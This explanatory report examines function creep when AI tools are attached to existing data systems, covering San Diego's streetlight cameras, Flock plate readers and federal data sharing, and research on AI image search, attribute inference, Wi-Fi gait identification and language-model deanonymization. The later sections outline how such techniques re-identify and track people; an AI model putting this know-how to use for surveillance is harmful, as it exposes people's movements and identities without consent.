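# Function creep when AI systems are connected to existing infrastructure

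## What function creep is and how AI adds to it

Function creep is the gradual spread of a data system into uses it was neither built nor approved for. An organisation collects data for one purpose and keeps them, and later someone finds another use for them. The system's character changes without anyone openly deciding that it should. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, mostly as a criticism. Function creep matters to anyone connecting AI to existing equipment, because an AI model can extract new information from old recordings without any change to the equipment.

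The *original purpose* of data is the use that a law, contract or notice stated when the data was collected. A *new use* is any use outside that purpose, including a new kind of analysis of the same data.

San Diego's streetlights are a well-documented case of function creep. In December 2016 the city council unanimously approved a contract to fit about 8,600 streetlights with energy-saving lamps and about 4,200 of them with sensors, including cameras. The San Diego City Attorney's Office explains in its *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) that software turned the video into anonymous codes, each recording a vehicle's size, speed, direction and time of passing. The video itself stayed on the pole for five days until new recordings overwrote it. The Los Angeles Times reported in *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019) that in August 2018 officers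 looking for footage of a killing noticed a camera in a streetlamp. By January 2020 the police had requested streetlight footage in more than 200 investigations.

### Koops's definition

Although "function creep" is a popular term, nobody had written a paper on the concept itself until Bert-Jaap Koops, who studies the regulation of technology at Tilburg University, published *The concept of function creep* (2021). He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data. The phrase is dense and easiest to read from the end.

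A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which depends on norms as well as engineering. A newly installed streetlight camera can record a fight on the pavement, but people have to decide whether recording fights for detectives is part of its proper activity. Koops limits the definition to systems that process data, which excludes a hammer used as a weapon.

A change is transformative when it alters the kind of system people have, not just the amount of work it does. Police access made San Diego's network a tool for criminal investigation, whereas more sensors for counting cars would only have made it larger. Koops argues that such a change is qualitative, even though it looks linear, like a series of small steps.

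The word "imperceptibly" separates function creep from ordinary innovation. Koops worries about changes that people do not sufficiently acknowledge as transformative and therefore never discuss. This can happen without secrecy. The San Diego police wrote a procedure for streetlight video in March 2019 and promised a log that the public could request, but two council members learned of the police access only when a reporter from the local news site Voice of San Diego told them.

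The change is contestable because that discussion never took place, so those who want the new use still have to justify it, and they may have good reasons. San Diego's police credited the streetlights with helping to solve more than 100 crimes, including a murder in which the footage followed one of the killers for ten blocks until he took off his mask. A city that held the debate might well have chosen to keep that use, as San Diego did a few years later.

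### What function creep is not

Project managers worry about the similar-sounding scope creep. APM, their British professional body, describes it in *What is scope creep and how can we mitigate it?* as the continual extension of a project's scope. Feature creep is the variety in which a product keeps gaining features. Scope creep damages a project's budget and schedule, whereas function creep affects the people in the data. Function creep also needs no new feature, since San Diego's cameras, for example, could record video from the start.

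Function creep also differs from an openly decided change of purpose, which opponents have a chance to defeat. San Diego switched its streetlight cameras off in 2020 and then passed an ordinance on surveillance technology. In August 2023, as Axios reported in *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023), the council voted 7-2 to bring the cameras back. It also voted 6-3 for *licence-plate readers*, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and turn each plate into searchable text with a time and a place.

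Koops's definition depends on whether the people deciding recognise the change for what it is, though, and a vote is only evidence that they did. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traced a series of public decisions in Sweden in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). An act of the early 1970s allowed preventive surveillance of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport, usually three people a year at most. Legislators accepted it only as a narrow exception. When the government proposed a much wider power in 2007, it cited the old act as evidence that the new one was not a significant departure. Every step was public, but the government did not acknowledge how far the law had moved.

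Abuse by an insider is easier to distinguish from function creep. TechSpot, in *Police are pulling people over* (2026), reported that dozens of officers had used license plate cameras to stalk former partners. Those officers broke a well-understood rule, and the cameras' proper use did not change. As a rough test, institutions disown abuse when it comes to light but defend functions that have crept in.

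### Kornweitz's objection

Koops's definition suggests that a system has a settled job and then drifts away from it. Arif Kornweitz disagrees in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. Kornweitz argues that developers build face recognition and similar systems so that customers can repurpose them, and that the capacity for further functions is a core feature. Creep is therefore the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems. On this view, treating each instance as an anomaly credits designers with control they never had. It also hides the power of those whose norms determine which uses count as correct. Wisman (2013) made a related argument in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design* about internet-connected devices, which start flows of data on their own.

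Kornweitz's main example is the UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive aid. When the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might think they were supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to the database, but the possibility of such a use was enough to put the workers in danger.

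This is not function creep by Koops's definition, since the system's activity never changed. That seems right, because a term that covered both a new use and the fear of one would be of little help to an auditor. But the case does show that a new partner can put people at risk before anyone processes a record.

Kornweitz is more convincing on how common function creep is, and nothing in Koops's wording contradicts him, since a change can be both contestable and routine. Goodman and Paul (2020) interpret the streetlight affair similarly in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*. The 2016 ordinance listed public safety among the uses of the poles, and the contract offered access to photos and video, so anyone who read the documents closely could have foreseen police use, but this possibility was not acknowledged. One council member told Voice of San Diego that city staff had assured him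 that law enforcement could not access the raw video.

Kornweitz extends the claim to any algorithmic system, which goes too far. San Diego's anonymous traffic codes stayed on a public platform indefinitely, but the police wanted the video, because only the video could identify anyone. A system that stores only counts leaves much less room for creep. Kornweitz also points out that not every repurposing is harmful. He cites Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who repurposed a health risk-scoring system as an object of study and found that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need.

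### New users, new purposes, new analysis

Function creep happens in three ways, often more than one at a time. One is that people outside the original group may get access. American prescription-monitoring databases began as a tool for prescribers. Pharmacy boards across the country then connected to them, and state laws gave police access, though the kind of data stayed the same. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* reports that the databases are now used in criminal investigations in many jurisdictions.

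The same users can also find new purposes for a system. Kornweitz gives the example of an employer that uses a system to control entry to its premises, and then to track attendance or detect whether workers wear masks. Similarly, activists in San Diego had understood that police access to streetlight footage was for certain serious crimes. Goodman and Paul write that officers used streetlight data at least 35 times in five days around the Black Lives Matter protests in May and June 2020, including for inquiries into misdemeanour vandalism.

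Finally, the analysis can change while the users and the data stay the same. The American Civil Liberties Union described a case in October 2026, which Greenwood (2026) covered in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*. Police have long looked up the cars of known suspects in plate records. AI can now find new suspects by searching everybody's movements for patterns that look suspicious. One driver said that an officer who stopped her on a road trip cited her "suspicious travel patterns" and showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car.

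*Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) argues that various changes to the data or the algorithm should count as repurposing even when the computational task stays the same, and should then be checked against the original purpose. By this argument, a police force may be repurposing its records even if it used them for policing before and still does. Officials easily miss changes of this kind. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, that data about calls were much less sensitive than their content. That judgement dated from when such data meant the numbers dialled from a landline, but legislators were still repeating it when mobile phones reported their location by the minute.

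Machine learning adds a form of function creep in which a trained model, rather than its training data, is reused for a new purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) warn in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that a model trained on data that patients released for clinical research could later be used to score insurance risks or screen job applicants. The hospital would not have to share the patients' records for this to happen.

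### An invented city and some terms

A hypothetical city has 400 traffic cameras, which it installed to time its signals. *Those white cameras mounted above traffic lights serve a little-known purpose* (Bea, 2026) describes real cameras that just keep traffic flowing. The hypothetical city's cameras record 4 million sightings a day, each being one vehicle passing one camera. These come from 300,000 distinct vehicles, so each vehicle is seen about 13 times a day on average. Timing the signals requires only vehicle counts, but the city also stores the video for a time. Then the company that supplies its video software offers an AI search agent. A member of staff could ask in ordinary language for, say, every white van that stopped near the hospital last week, and get a list.

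An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by choosing and calling *tools*, which are functions such as a database query or a camera search. For the white vans, the agent might search the cameras near the hospital, run the matching images through a plate-reading tool, and then look up the plates in the register of parking permits. Using one tool's output as the next tool's input is called *tool composition*. Here it produces a list of people near a hospital, which none of the tools could have produced alone.

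Data protection law distinguishes the *controller*, which decides why and how to use data, from the *processor*, which handles them on the controller's behalf. In the invented city, the transport department is the controller and the video company is its processor, as long as the company makes no such decisions itself. *Purpose limitation* is the legal rule that nobody may take data collected for one stated purpose and use them for an incompatible one.

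The remaining terms concern the city's records and how long it keeps data. *Provenance* is a record of where a piece of data came from, under what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. A *purpose label* is a machine-readable tag that lists the allowed uses of a piece of data, such as "signal timing" for the invented city's video. The *retention period* is how long an organisation keeps data before deleting it. San Diego's was five days for streetlight video. A *search log* records who searched a system, when, what they searched for, and the reason they gave.

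### Why new analysis escapes review

Until the agent arrives, the cost of labour probably protects drivers in the invented city better than any rule. Its 400 cameras produce 9,600 hours of video a day, which would take 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. So staff look only when they have a reason and already know roughly where and when to look. With an agent, they can search on a hunch at little cost. San Diego's police procedure required a programme manager to weigh requests for footage against their cost, a check that weakens as searching gets cheaper.

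Procurement also slowed function creep. A city that wanted a new surveillance function usually had to buy a device, which required a budget line, a contract and sometimes a vote. Seattle's 2017 ordinance lets the public weigh the costs and benefits of surveillance technology, including software, before the city obtains it, as the ACLU of Washington (2017) explained. In practice, the review starts from requests. According to the City of Seattle's *Q2 2025 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025), staff removed requests for "standard software" as inapplicable. A search function that arrives in an update to a video system the city already owns may generate no request, and if someone does file one, staff could easily mistake the function for standard software. This is an inference from how the review is triggered, not from a Seattle case.

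Staff may also not know that their tools use AI. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) studied the Seattle ordinance and efforts in five other cities. In notable cases, government employees did not identify regulated surveillance tools as relying on algorithms or machine learning. A department that thinks of its system as cameras and storage has little reason to report that the software has new functions.

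Lawmakers can also require review of surveillance technology that a city already owns. The ordinance that San Diego passed in 2022, after the streetlight affair, requires both existing technology and new purchases to go through community engagement, a privacy advisory board and a council vote, Cities Today reported. A rule like that would cover the invented city's agent only if a change in the software were enough to send the cameras back for review.

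## Tracing what an existing system records and who receives it

People can tell that a camera network has acquired a new use only if they have a record of what it did before. The first step, before any decision about AI, is therefore to make an inventory with one entry for each sensor, log and database table. Each entry lists what the source records and in how much detail, what its owner promised the people recorded, who can query it, where copies go, and how long each copy is kept.

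### Filling in the entries

An entry should list what the equipment captures, which is usually more than its owner wants. US Justice Department agencies assess a system's privacy risks on a form that covers every kind of personal information the system will foreseeably handle, whether or not anyone specifically requested it. In its completed form for plate readers, *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National License Plate Reader Program* (2024), the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) noted that the photographs can also show passers-by and, through the windows, a car's occupants. Reading plates doesn't require images of these people, but an AI image search might find them, so the entry should include them.

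The record should quote the promise word for word, with its date, so that later readers can compare a new use with the original wording. The San Diego City Attorney's Office did much of this work for the city's streetlights in January 2020, setting out the kinds of data, who owned them, who could see them and how long the city kept them. The council had approved the contract three years earlier, but official documents still disagreed. The City Attorney wrote that the city kept the anonymous traffic codes indefinitely, while a city fact sheet, *Smart Streetlights* (2019), gave seven years. If each entry names its source, somebody can investigate such differences.

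### Flows missing from the paperwork

Contracts and notices describe a system as its buyer understood it, but data often leave through a setting that neither mentions. Flock Safety's license plate readers are a well-documented example. More than 100,000 are in use across the United States, NOTUS reported in *D.C. Won't Say How It's Using Its Flock Cameras*. Each customer can keep its camera network private or share it with chosen agencies, every agency within a set radius, the whole state or the whole country.

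In July 2025 researchers at the University of Washington began asking 48 police agencies in the state for the list of networks each agency shared, the log of its own searches, and the log of outsiders' searches of its cameras. The UW Center for Human Rights reported in *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) that the records did not match. Renton's police listed 91 organisations that shared data with them, yet their searches ran across as many as 6,511 networks. In many cities, organisations missing from the sharing list had made thousands of searches. Several records officers did not seem to know how to produce the reports. The city of Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run them and so had no records to release.

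Much of the gap probably comes from National Lookup, a setting that lets agencies across the country search an agency's cameras once it ticks one box. *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025), published by the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that Flock told a US senator that 75% of its police customers had enrolled. A sharing list alone is therefore weak evidence of who can search an agency's cameras. Neither Renton nor Prosser listed an organisation outside Washington state, but the federal Border Patrol searched the cameras of both.

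A records request from a local newspaper, the Mountain View Voice (2026), led police in Mountain View, California, to discover that nationwide search had been on from August to November 2024, when the city had a single camera. Statewide search had been on for all the city's cameras for 17 months. The City of Mountain View maintains that the vendor, Flock, turned on nationwide search without the department's permission or knowledge. Flock had kept no records for that period, so it could not determine whether any plate data had been shared. The police switched the cameras off. An owner can guard against this by exporting the sharing settings and search logs every month and keeping dated copies, since the vendor may not keep its own.

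A contract can also permit data sharing that the system's settings appear to block. Stanley writes that Flock's standard agreement gives the company a perpetual licence to disclose a police department's data "for investigative purposes", even if the department lets only its own officers see that data. Boston's police had the clause changed. Whoever compiles the inventory needs to read the vendor's full terms as well as the order form.

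Some data flows involve no search. Plate readers compare each passing car with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, describes one such list, used by agencies across the country, that targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Because no officer types a query, search logs won't show these comparisons, so the inventory should list every automatic comparison and alert separately.

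### How Flock's plate readers gained new functions

Flock, founded in 2017, began with solar-powered plate readers that feed a central database. The readers were new hardware, and their buyers have included police forces, school districts, housing authorities, shops and neighbourhood associations. 10News reported that San Diego got the plate readers its council approved in 2023 through the streetlight contract with Ubicquia, which had Flock as its subcontractor.

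The next function, which Flock calls Vehicle Fingerprint, lets officers search for a car by make and colour, or by features such as a roof rack, a bumper sticker or a broken window. The UW Center cites a March 2021 Vice article, among other reports, as a source on this function, so it probably dates from then or earlier. The software works on photographs the cameras already take, so a city that had approved "plate readers" could now find a car without its plate number, with no new purchase to put to a vote.

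Nationwide searching was in place by March 2021, when Vice described a Flock network called TALON. It added no cameras. An administrator enrolled an agency by ticking the National Lookup box, though Mountain View says its police department was enrolled without anyone there taking any action. In March 2025, Flock disabled the feature for agencies in California, where state law bars sharing plate data across state lines. It added a warning label to the enrolment screen the following month.

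In February 2025 Flock Safety launched FreeForm, which lets officers search images using ordinary language, such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". *The Future of Investigations* (Flock Safety, 2025) presented it as an enhancement to Vehicle Fingerprint, and police departments could apply for early access. FreeForm searches customers' existing video and plate-reader systems, so it needs no new hardware. Within months, officers could also use it to search cameras shared by other agencies, search video footage for people by descriptions such as "man in blue hoodie with backpack", and set alerts for such descriptions.

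When the search was extended to shared cameras, a department that had agreed to share plate reads was now sharing images that strangers could search by description. Its inventory entry for those cameras could therefore go out of date because of a decision by Flock. Flock adopted a moderation policy to prevent subjective and invasive searches. However, *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, found at least hundreds of searches for people, some of which mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

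In the same month as FreeForm, Flock announced Nova, a platform that joins plate data to emergency-call records, police files and "open-source intelligence" (information from public or commercial sources). According to leaked recordings and chats in 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*, a Flock employee told colleagues that police would be able to "jump from LPR [licence-plate reader] to person" and on to relatives and associates. Nova could draw on 20 data sources, which each agency could switch on or off. Some employees questioned the plan to include hacked data, and Flock later said that it would not supply data taken from the dark web. Nova needed no new hardware, but it was the largest of the five changes because officers had previously needed another database to get a name from a plate.

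San Diego's police signed up for a one-year Nova pilot in December 2025 without going to the council or the privacy board, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The city's surveillance ordinance is supposed to bring existing technology under review, but the lieutenant in charge argued that it exempts tools that analyse data from technology the city has already approved. The board learned of the contract from Axios. "If something is exempt it never gets to us," its chair said. The police say that they never activated Nova, that it would not have taken in plate-reader data and that they no longer plan to use it. But under the lieutenant's reading, the exemption would also cover vehicle descriptions, FreeForm and most of what an AI vendor could offer a city that already owns cameras.

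### Where the plate data went

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police were searching Flock's license plate data on behalf of ICE, which had no contract with the company. The evidence was a search log from the police in Danville, Illinois, which contained more than 4,000 immigration-related searches by police forces around the country between June 2024 and early May 2025. Reason magazine noted that Illinois law prohibits that use of plate data. The searches came to light only because officers had typed words such as "ICE" as the reason for the search. Others typed "investigation", so the true number could be higher.

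In May 2025 a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office in Washington ran two searches, each across 89 networks, and gave "ICE" as the reason. The UW Center found matching entries in the logs of at least ten other agencies. All of them had given Yakima access, but none had agreed to search on ICE's behalf.

Federal officers also searched directly. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reports that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, and that one police department told reporters it had not known it was sharing with the agency. In Washington state, the UW Center found Border Patrol searches in the logs of at least 17 agencies, ten of which had never explicitly authorised them.

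Flock's account has changed. In June 2025 its chief executive, Garrett Langley, called sharing "a local decision", not his or Flock's. By 25 August, in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) conceded that "we clearly communicated poorly". Flock had run limited pilots with two parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and had not built separate permissions for federal users. In January 2026 the company's web page still denied working with ICE "or any other sub-agency" of DHS. The October version, Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), limits that denial to ICE and gives dates for seven federal pilots, all now over. It also maintains that customers own their data, that Flock never shares it on its own and that there is no hidden back door.

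Flock's list of pilots is consistent with the records that others obtained. Flock says its pilot with Customs and Border Protection ran from 9 May to 24 August 2025, the same period in which the UW Center found Border Patrol searches. Its pilots with the federal firearms bureau's Louisville and Nashville offices cover the months when Mountain View's camera was open to searches from across the country. The city named the bureau's Kentucky and Nashville offices among those that searched the camera.

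Flock removed federal agencies from statewide and nationwide lookup in August 2025, which implies that they had been included before. The simplest explanation is that a pilot gave the Border Patrol the same access as any police force, so every department that had opened its cameras to nationwide lookup had also opened them to the Border Patrol. The UW Center could not confirm this, because the records it received did not show which departments had turned the setting on. If so, Flock is right that it built no back door, and the departments are right that nobody asked them about federal users. This explanation does not account for Mountain View, which says it never turned the setting on.

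Flock has added controls since then. Sharing with federal agencies is now off by default, and an administrator can block it entirely with one switch. Fortune (2026) reported in August that cities can also block outside searches tied to immigration. These controls depend on which account runs the search or what reason the user enters, so an officer can still search as a favour for someone else. After the reforms that followed 404 Media's first report, the outlet found that Florida's wildlife police were running searches for ICE.

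Outsiders uncovered most of this. Besides the newspaper in Mountain View, a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, found through a records request that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's plate data. The city could have pulled the same reports itself at any time. It then covered its cameras, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm that lists such cases.

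### The federal plate database

The federal government has been building a national database of license plate data from local cameras, including Flock's. Flock denies compiling one from its customers' data, insisting that "no such database exists." 404 Media's September 2026 article *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* (Koebler, 2026) traces the federal database to High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA), a grant programme from the 1980s that the White House drug policy office oversees. HIDTA's 33 regional programmes cover all 50 states. They gather plate data from local police cameras and hold it on federal servers, where other agencies can search it, including some with no camera contract of their own.

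Georgia cities cannot run plate readers on state road land without signing an agreement with HIDTA. Flock Safety's *Georgia DOT LPR Camera Sharing Process* confirms this rule and adds that it applies only to cameras on that land, whose readings become available to Georgia users of HIDTA's national system. Even if a city tightened every sharing control in its Flock account, it would still have to share those readings.

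Some of the data also goes to the DEA's National License Plate Reader Program. According to the DEA's own assessment, local police send readings to a regional hub, which may be a HIDTA office, and the hub's agreements allow it to pass them on. By December 2024 the DEA had agreements with more than 250 agencies and hubs. It built the system to catch drug traffickers on major routes, but partner agencies can also use it for traffic stops and missing-person cases, and the DEA considers these uses compatible with the original purpose. The DEA also planned to add cameras at border crossings and a map that would merge plate records with other data. EPIC (2023), a privacy organisation, pointed out in a coalition letter that Congress never authorised the programme.

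Each copy in a chain like this has its own retention period, so when a city deletes its copy on schedule, the others can remain. Flock's default was 30 days, though the company announced a cut to seven in August 2026. The DEA keeps readings for up to 90 days, and an officer who saves a result to a case file keeps it under their own agency's rules.

State laws did limit what the DEA's system received, at least until the end of 2024. The DEA acknowledged that the system could not receive data from states with laws stricter than its settings, such as those requiring earlier deletion. The agency was developing settings for each state so that it could receive the data under that state's rules. The DEA also requires users who search on someone else's behalf to name that person and agency. None of the log fields that the UW Center lists for Flock records this information.

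### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's smart streetlights sent data to fewer outside recipients, and their paperwork revealed more about what they could record. General Electric offered the city a $30 million loan for the new lamps and sensors, to be repaid over 13 years from energy savings. Voice of San Diego reported that the hearings lasted a few minutes and that council members mostly asked about maintenance and the interest rate. Yet a page in the council members' documents listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" beside "Parking". An official filling in an inventory entry from that page and the contract in 2016 would have had to write "video of people in the street" under what the system records.

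San Diego's first policy on the streetlight data dates from February 2019, six months after police first asked for footage and about a month after the San Diego Reader, a local newspaper, requested records of one streetlight's data. In a fact sheet that May, the city promised that police could request video only for serious crimes. Eight months later, the City Attorney's breakdown of cases included 11 vandalism cases and one illegal dumping case. The fact sheet also stressed that the streetlights had no licence-plate readers. Four years later, the council put plate readers and cameras on 500 streetlights, Axios reported.

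In December 2025 the council renewed its approval, by 6-2 for the streetlights and 5-3 for the plate readers. On 16 November 2026 it voted 7-0 to break with Flock (PANA, *The Flock fight was not a one-off*, 2026, a community group's repost of a newspaper article). In *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, Hindmon and Rusch (2026) attribute the change to members who switched sides amid worries about privacy and police abuse. Undoing the use was comparatively simple, at least for the original network, because the city owned the video and the poles soon overwrote it, so the only lasting copies were those that police had retrieved.

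### The invented city's inventory

The invented city's transport department traces its own data before giving the video company's search agent access to it. Suppose the department keeps video for 30 days. It starts with the contract and the public notices, then checks the settings pages and asks the company for a year of logs. The resulting entries are as follows.

| Source | What it records | Promise to the people recorded | Who can query it | Where copies go |
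|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from 400 cameras | Vehicles, readable plates in most lanes, pedestrians; kept 30 days | "Signal timing", on signs and in the council paper | Control-room staff; the video company's support engineers | Live feed to the county traffic centre; company backup, retention unknown |
| Vehicle counts | Vehicles per lane every five minutes; kept indefinitely | "Anonymous traffic statistics", on the city website | Anyone | Public download |
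| Parking-permit register | Name, address and plate of each permit holder | "To administer your permit", on the application form | Parking office | Nightly export to the enforcement contractor |
| Video system's search log | User, time and camera, with no reason given; kept 90 days | None | The video company's administrators | None found |

The council paper mentions neither the county feed nor the company backup. An engineer found the feed on a settings page, where someone had ticked a box during installation, and found the backup in an annex to the contract. The transport department still has to ask whether the county records the feed, who can watch it there, and how long the company keeps its backup.

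The data in the first row also contains far more about individuals than "signal timing" suggests. At 4 million sightings a day, 30 days of video contain 120 million. If the same 300,000 vehicles are on the road every day, that is about 400 sightings of each, and the permit register could link a name to any vehicle with a permit. The department should also record, with the date, that nobody has extracted those sightings yet, because the entry will be the only evidence of what the system did before the agent was connected.

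## Working out what AI can extract from the same data

The invented city's transport department has noted that nobody has yet extracted the 120 million vehicle sightings in its video. Before connecting the search agent, the department needs to find out what the agent could extract. AI can get new information from old recordings in four ways: it can search images by description, infer facts that nobody recorded, link records until they identify a person, and flag unusual patterns without starting from a suspect. One product may do all four, so trying out the search box may test only part of it.

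### Searching images that nobody labelled

Finding a white van in an archive used to require someone to tag the images or train software to detect white vans. Newer systems compare text with images directly. *TraVEL* (2026), a paper on searching driving videos, describes the usual method. A model turns each video into a list of numbers, called a vector, and turns a typed description into a vector of the same length. The system then ranks the videos by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the description's vector.

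Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the description "white van with a ladder" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a photo of such a van becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a photo of a red hatchback becomes (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the van and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for the hatchback, so the van ranks first.

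The model learns to match phrases to pictures by training on captioned images. *STaG* (Ji, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, which takes a batch of images with their captions and adjusts the model until each image scores higher with its own caption than with the others in the batch. After enough batches, the model can do this with pictures from outside its training set.

The system computes each image's vector once and stores it, so a search requires only one new vector and many fast multiplications. If each vector had 512 numbers of four bytes, the vectors for all 120 million sightings would take up about 250 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The vectors are also a new record about drivers, and they could be kept longer than the video unless the deletion schedule covers them.

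Flock's FreeForm already lets police search for vehicles by description. *T2I-VeRW* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this kind of search from 14,668 images of 1,796 vehicles, with descriptions of parts such as mirrors, lights and roofs. Its system ranked the right vehicle first for 55.2% of descriptions. On an older, smaller test, whose descriptions mention details such as windscreen stickers, the figure was 29.2%, 3.7 points better than the best earlier method. The first result is therefore often wrong, though a detective can look through a whole page of results. The system also ranks a vehicle first when the wanted one never passed a camera, so police could suspect an owner who wasn't involved.

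Wang and colleagues trained their system on images that already had descriptions. Writing descriptions by hand for every new camera site is expensive, but this no longer protects unlabelled footage because a model can write them. In *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search*, Ye, Ji and colleagues (2026) started with 1.2 million unlabelled images of people. Their model generates questions and answers about each person's clothes and accessories, compares the person with someone who looks similar to bring out small differences, and rewrites the result in several styles. This produced 3.6 million image-text pairs, with descriptions averaging 61 words, about twice as long as those in earlier collections. Because some descriptions are wrong, the search system gives less weight to pairs that match badly.

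Ji and colleagues worked on adapting a search system to a new site, where the operator has plenty of images but no descriptions of them. Machines can write the descriptions, but in a recognisably different style from what a person would type, and a system trained only on them works poorly with human queries. The researchers therefore also trained the system on an older collection in which each photo has both a human and a machine description, which teaches it to ignore the style. They suggest it could be used to search surveillance footage for suspects and missing persons.

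A system may be able to follow a vehicle without reading its plate. In *Zero-Shot Semantic Re-Identification for Autonomous Driving* (2026), software cuts each object out of a street image and a model writes one line describing what distinguishes it. The software then turns that line into a vector and looks for similar vectors in other images. The method needs no training on the street in question. Blurring plates would therefore not rule out tracking, though the method would probably fail to tell identical white vans apart.

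### Inferring facts that nobody recorded

Suppose a car passes the invented city's hospital camera early every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and again four hours later. The driver may be a dialysis patient or a part-time ward cleaner, though no camera recorded either fact. A neighbour who noticed the pattern could make the same guess about one car, but a model could make it about every car in the city.

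In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could infer personal attributes such as gender, occupation and income from everyday videos. They collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had already published online, half of them shorter than 26 seconds. Another 60 people guessed the same attributes from the videos, and the models did better than these human judges on every attribute.

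Models were more accurate on the harder attributes when the prompt told them to reason in steps or play a role. Frames chosen for the objects in them revealed more than random frames. The models' explanations were unreliable. They often cited mobile phones as evidence, although the presence of a phone made their guesses worse. An official who asks a model why it classified a driver as poor may get a plausible reason that had little to do with the answer.

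These videos reveal more than traffic footage because people filmed their own lives and chose to publish the result, so the finding that models outdo human judges may not apply to a camera above a junction. There is also little other research. Studies of this kind of indirect inference make up only 5.8% of the published privacy work surveyed in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), and many of them predate large language models. Location is an exception. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes how reasoning models with web search work out private locations from ordinary photos by comparing hypotheses and looking up clues.

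In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology identified people without a camera, using signals that Wi-Fi devices exchange to keep a connection fast. These signals are part of beamforming, in which an access point aims its signal at each device. To aim, the access point regularly sends out a test packet, and each device measures how the packet arrived and sends back a compressed report. Walls, furniture and bodies all change the signal, so a person walking past affects the reports. The devices send these reports unencrypted, so any Wi-Fi device in range can collect them without the network's password.

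The researchers recorded 197 people walking through a room and had usable reports from 161 of them. Each walked past 40 times at a normal pace, and a typical walk produced about 40 reports over about four seconds. They trained a simple neural network on 80% of the walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the right person 99.5% of the time. To check that it had not just learned the conditions of each session, they also tested it on recordings of the empty room taken between participants, which it linked to the person before or after only about 2% of the time.

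The conditions suited the method, however. The researchers tested the network only on people it had been trained on. Participants wore no baggy clothes, skirts or heels. Each took part for an hour at most, so the training and test walks came from the same visit, and the researchers list long-term robustness as an open question. Accuracy mostly fell below 5% when they tested the network on a different antenna position from the one used in training.

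A café or a busy street would meet few of these conditions, but a workplace meets more of them because its staff are a known group, its access points stay in place, and its door badges record who came in and when, which would supply the training labels. An employer might be able to turn its office Wi-Fi into an attendance system that works without badges, although no one has shown this over months as clothes and furniture change. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) notes that the same reports, which engineers designed solely to adjust the connection, can also expose gestures and a person's position.

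### Linking records until they identify a person

Removing names from records protects people less than it seems to. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the movements of 1.5 million mobile phone users without their names and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and an older one by Latanya Sweeney, who showed that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans.

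Naming a person who has been singled out requires a second source that contains the name and overlaps with the first. The invented city has an easy one, since its permit register lists names and plates. Even if the transport department replaced each plate with a fixed random code, a car that passes 13 cameras a day would still leave a distinctive trail. Anyone who knew from parking receipts where it had been on four occasions could probably find its code and trace the rest of its movements. The 95% figure comes from phones, so the exact share for cars would differ.

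Until recently, this kind of matching required structured data or a skilled investigator who could spend hours on one person. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do it using ordinary writing. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person drawn from their posts and let it search the web. The agent proposed identities for 251 users and was right about 226, or 67% of the original 338. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

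In their second experiment, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model first summarised what each user had revealed. The system turned the summaries into vectors and found the 100 closest candidates for each profile. A model then reasoned about which candidate fitted best, and a final step scored its confidence so that the system could give no answer in doubtful cases.

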